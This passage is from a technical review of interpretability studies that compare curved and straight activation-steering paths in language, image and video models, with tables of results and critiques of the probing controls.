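where a small positive $\varepsilon$ prevents large moves that hardly affect the output. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, define a metric of this form. In practice they optimize a whole path at once, searching for activations $h_t$ that minimize the total squared distance between $F(h_t)$ and a series of target outputs. They call the result a pullback path.

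They also describe a metric based on density, in which a step counts as longer where activations are rare. The straight line from Monday to Thursday has length 1.95 and the arc has length 2.69. If distances off the circle count three times as much, the straight line has a length of up to 5.85, and the arc is the shorter route.

*Curveball Steering* (2026) builds curved paths with polynomial kernel PCA, which finds principal components among polynomial combinations of the coordinates. It steers within those components and then adds back the part of the activation that they do not capture.

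### Centroid paths in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues tested centroid paths at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B for temperature, age, years, colours and weekdays. They divided each concept's range into 5 to 10 bins, averaged the activations in each bin and placed 5 to 10 points between consecutive averages. For temperature, the prompt gave a number of degrees and continued with "which is". As they moved the activation along the path, the probabilities of seven words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly and predictably.

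The results are plots without scores, and the experiment does not include a comparison with a single straight line, so it does not show that a curved path is better than a straight one. Bhalla and colleagues themselves describe temperature and age as lines.

Their procedure may not suit circles. They steer by adding the displacement that runs from the overall mean to the target and, as they describe it, do not remove the base prompt's own position. This matters little on a line, because they choose a base prompt near the middle of the range, but no day is near the mean on the circle of days of the week. Adding Monday's displacement to a prompt about Wednesday therefore gives a vector that points at Tuesday instead of Monday.

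### Curved and straight paths on the same tasks

Wurgaft and colleagues compared the two kinds of path in the same model, at layer 28. They prompted it with simple additions, such as finding the day four days after Monday, the letter two places after M or the age of someone five years older than Alice. They averaged the activations for each correct answer in a subspace of 64 principal components and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted another curve to the averages of the model's output distributions.

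They then steered from one answer to another in 50 steps, using up to 50 pairs of answers per task and 16 prompts. At each step they measured the Bhattacharyya distance, $-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$, between the output and the nearest point on the output curve. This distance is zero for identical distributions. The table gives the sum of these distances over the path, and the correlation of distances between activations, measured along the curve or in a straight line, with distances along the output curve.

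| Task | Departure, curved path | Departure, straight path | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Outputs on the straight path depart 2.8 times as far on average. They often jump between non-neighbouring values, and near the middle an unrelated word sometimes becomes more likely than any single answer.

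The absolute size of the departure varies widely between tasks. For weekdays, the straight path's average per step is 0.019, about the distance between giving Tuesday a probability of 100 per cent and 96 per cent. For ages it is 0.27, which corresponds to 100 and 58 per cent. These averages include points near both ends, where any path is close to the curve, so the middle of a long path can be much worse. Even so, the practical gain from following the curve looks small for weekdays.

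Curved steering replaces only the 64 components and leaves the rest of the prompt's activation unchanged, whereas straight steering replaces the whole activation. Some of the difference in their results may therefore come from straight steering losing information about the prompt, rather than from the shape of the path. Steering along a straight line within the same 64 components would be a fairer comparison.

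The near-perfect correlations are less informative than they look. If neighbouring letters are about equally spaced along the curve in both spaces, the distance between any two letters is roughly proportional to the number of steps between them, so the distances in the two spaces must correlate strongly. Curves through the letters in a shuffled order might give correlations almost as high, so they would be a useful control.

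The pullback paths provide better evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues chose 20 target outputs along the output curve and searched for activations that produce them, starting from a straight line. The solutions moved towards the activation curve, although the search did not use it. The curve explained 47 per cent (ages) to 78 per cent (letters) of the variance of these solutions, compared with 23 to 42 per cent for straight lines. A close match is easier to get at layer 28 of 32 than in the middle of the network, because few layers remain before the output.

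### Surfaces, uncertainty and a video model

Curved steering can also control two coordinates separately. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the positions of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama 2,048 words from a random walk on it. The model learns from such a prompt which words are neighbours. Steering along a fitted surface changed the row while keeping the column, or the reverse, whereas steering in a straight line jumped from one end to the other.

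When weekday prompts to Llama 3.1 70B were grouped by the size of the number added, each group formed its own circle, and together the circles resembled a curved cylinder. Moving around a circle changed the day in order, and the model was less certain of its answers for groups with larger numbers. Position off one curve can therefore be meaningful, so a straight path may change the model's confidence along with the day.

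*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a related effect in a language model whose predictions for a number form a bell curve. Steering along the straight line between the average activations for means of 300 and 700 makes the predictions too spread out when their mean reaches 500. Steering through the averages for intermediate means keeps the standard deviation close to its original value of 100. If the straight path produced an equal mixture of the two end distributions, the standard deviation would be 224.

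Wurgaft and colleagues' last experiment uses a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. The activations for the car's positions lie on a curve that bends back on itself, and the straight-line distance between them has a correlation of 0.06 with distance along the output curve. Steering along a straight path produces frames in which the car is blurred or ambiguously placed, then jumps to its destination. When steering follows the curve, the car moves smoothly up the hill.

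The frames, which the network itself produces, are more convincing than the correlations. For this experiment, the researchers computed the "output" distribution over positions from the distance between an activation and each position's average activation, so the activation and output curves agree largely by construction.

### Steering images with blocks

The methods so far need values with a known order. Fel and colleagues avoid this requirement in SDXL, a model that generates images from text, by moving within a block of their block-sparse dictionary. They prompted SDXL for a pretzel and, during four steps of the generation, fixed the pretzel block to values it had taken on other images. This produced pretzels with different shapes.

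For a more systematic path, they fitted a Kohonen map, a grid of points $w_j$ that adapts to the data. For each block vector $z$ from the data, the algorithm finds the nearest grid point $j^*$ and moves it and its neighbours on the grid towards $z$:

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j + \eta\,h(j, j^*)\,(z - w_j),$$

where $h$ decreases with distance on the grid. The researchers then set the block to each grid point in turn and generated one image per point. Neighbouring points give similar images. In the grid for hats, the angle of the brim and the shape of the crown change gradually, although neither axis of the grid has a simple meaning.

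Fel and colleagues show these results as images, without scores or a measured baseline. They argue that moving within the dense part of a block keeps images natural, while moving in an arbitrary direction might not. One could test this by rating how natural the grid images look compared with images from random points of equal length in the same block, and from an SAE atom at several strengths. The experiment shows that a block can offer a range of variations without labels, which is useful for exploration. Steering within a block gives less control than the weekday curve, because one doesn't know in advance which point produces a particular hat.

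### Linear and circular probes

Curvature causes fewer problems for probing. Number the days on the circle from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. The best linear probe for this number explains 66 per cent of its variance and predicts 2 for Monday and 4 for Sunday, because the numbering jumps where the circle closes. A circular probe instead fits two linear maps, for the cosine and the sine of the angle, and combines them:

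$$\hat\theta = \operatorname{atan2}(w_s \cdot x + b_s,\; w_c \cdot x + b_c).$$

This recovers every day exactly. Its only non-linear step is fixed in advance, so it is barely more flexible than a linear probe.

An ordinary linear classifier can detect a particular day, because a straight line can separate any corner of a heptagon from the other six. Linear regression can also work on an open curve, as it does for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Wurgaft and colleagues found that a linear probe recovers the car's position with an $R^2$ of about 0.95 and its velocity with an $R^2$ of about 0.90. Steering along a straight line fails on the same activations, because a steered activation has to be right in every direction that later layers use, whereas a probe needs only one projection that changes steadily with the feature.

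### What a flexible probe can invent

More flexible probes, such as small neural networks, can compute properties that the model does not. Suppose an activation stores the month and day of a birthday separately. A non-linear probe could learn to predict the star sign from them, even if no later layer combines the two. Its accuracy would show that the activation contains enough information to work out the star sign, but not that the model represents star signs.

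Even a circular probe can find a circle that isn't in the activations. In a 4,096-dimensional space, the average activations for the seven days of the week almost always differ in six independent directions, so two linear maps can place them at any angles. The probe can therefore perfectly fit any of the 360 orders of the days around a circle, not counting rotations and reflections. Testing it on new prompts about the same days would not reveal the problem, because it only has to identify the day and output the angle fitted to it.

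A better test trains the probe without one day and then checks the angle it predicts for that day, or uses phrases such as "very late on Monday" that should fall between two days. Training the same probe on shuffled day orders gives a baseline. Training it on activations from an untrained network with the same architecture shows how much of its success comes from the input words alone.

Fel and colleagues use a different control for the block that represents the angle of curves in InceptionV1. As the angle goes once around, 59 per cent of the variation in the block follows a wave with one cycle, 18 per cent follows one with two cycles, and 12 per cent follows one with three. A sum of enough waves can fit any response, so some of the variation at higher frequencies could be an artefact. To check, they gave the block an input containing only the one-cycle wave and matched random noise. The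 two-cycle and three-cycle waves then each accounted for 0.04 per cent of the variation.

This control rules out noise, but it doesn't show that the network uses the faster waves separately. A neuron that responds as $\max(0, \cos\theta)$ has 15 per cent of its variation in a two-cycle wave only because ReLU cuts off the negative half of the cosine. Testing for separate use would require changing one wave while holding the others fixed and looking for a specific change in the output.

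Comparisons between dictionaries can also be biased when one dictionary has more freedom to fit the labels. Fel and colleagues report that the best single block detects an ImageNet class better than the best SAE latent at every level of sparsity they tried. But they used the class labels to fit a direction within each block, whereas an SAE latent has only one direction. Fitting a direction within a random group of SAE latents, with the group the same size as the block, would show how much this extra freedom contributes.

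### When a straight line is enough

A straight path is enough to replace one day with another. For example, the straight and curved paths from Monday to Thursday both end at Thursday's average activation. Between neighbouring values, the straight line also stays close to the curve. The curve matters for reaching intermediate values, controlling the strength of an intervention, and applying the same change from many starting points.

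Some concepts also have no known intermediate values. With only two classes, such as refusing and complying, a curve fitted through the two centroids is a straight line. Wurgaft and colleagues cite Bigelow and colleagues (2025), who found that when a concept has a single direction, steering raises its log-probability linearly. A fixed vector is then simple to compute and its effect is easy to predict, as long as the direction works the same way in the contexts of interest.

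Finding curves also takes more work. Wurgaft and colleagues used templates in which little varied except the concept, and they supplied the order of the letters and ages themselves. They measured only the next token. They leave refusal, sycophancy and persuasion to future work, along with methods for finding the coordinates without labels.

So far, following a curve has helped with concepts that have many ordered values and that the model's output displays directly, such as months, letters, ages, the mean of a predicted number, places on a grid learned from the prompt, and the position of a car. It has also helped with weekdays, though the measured gain is small. For temperature, a straight line may work just as well.
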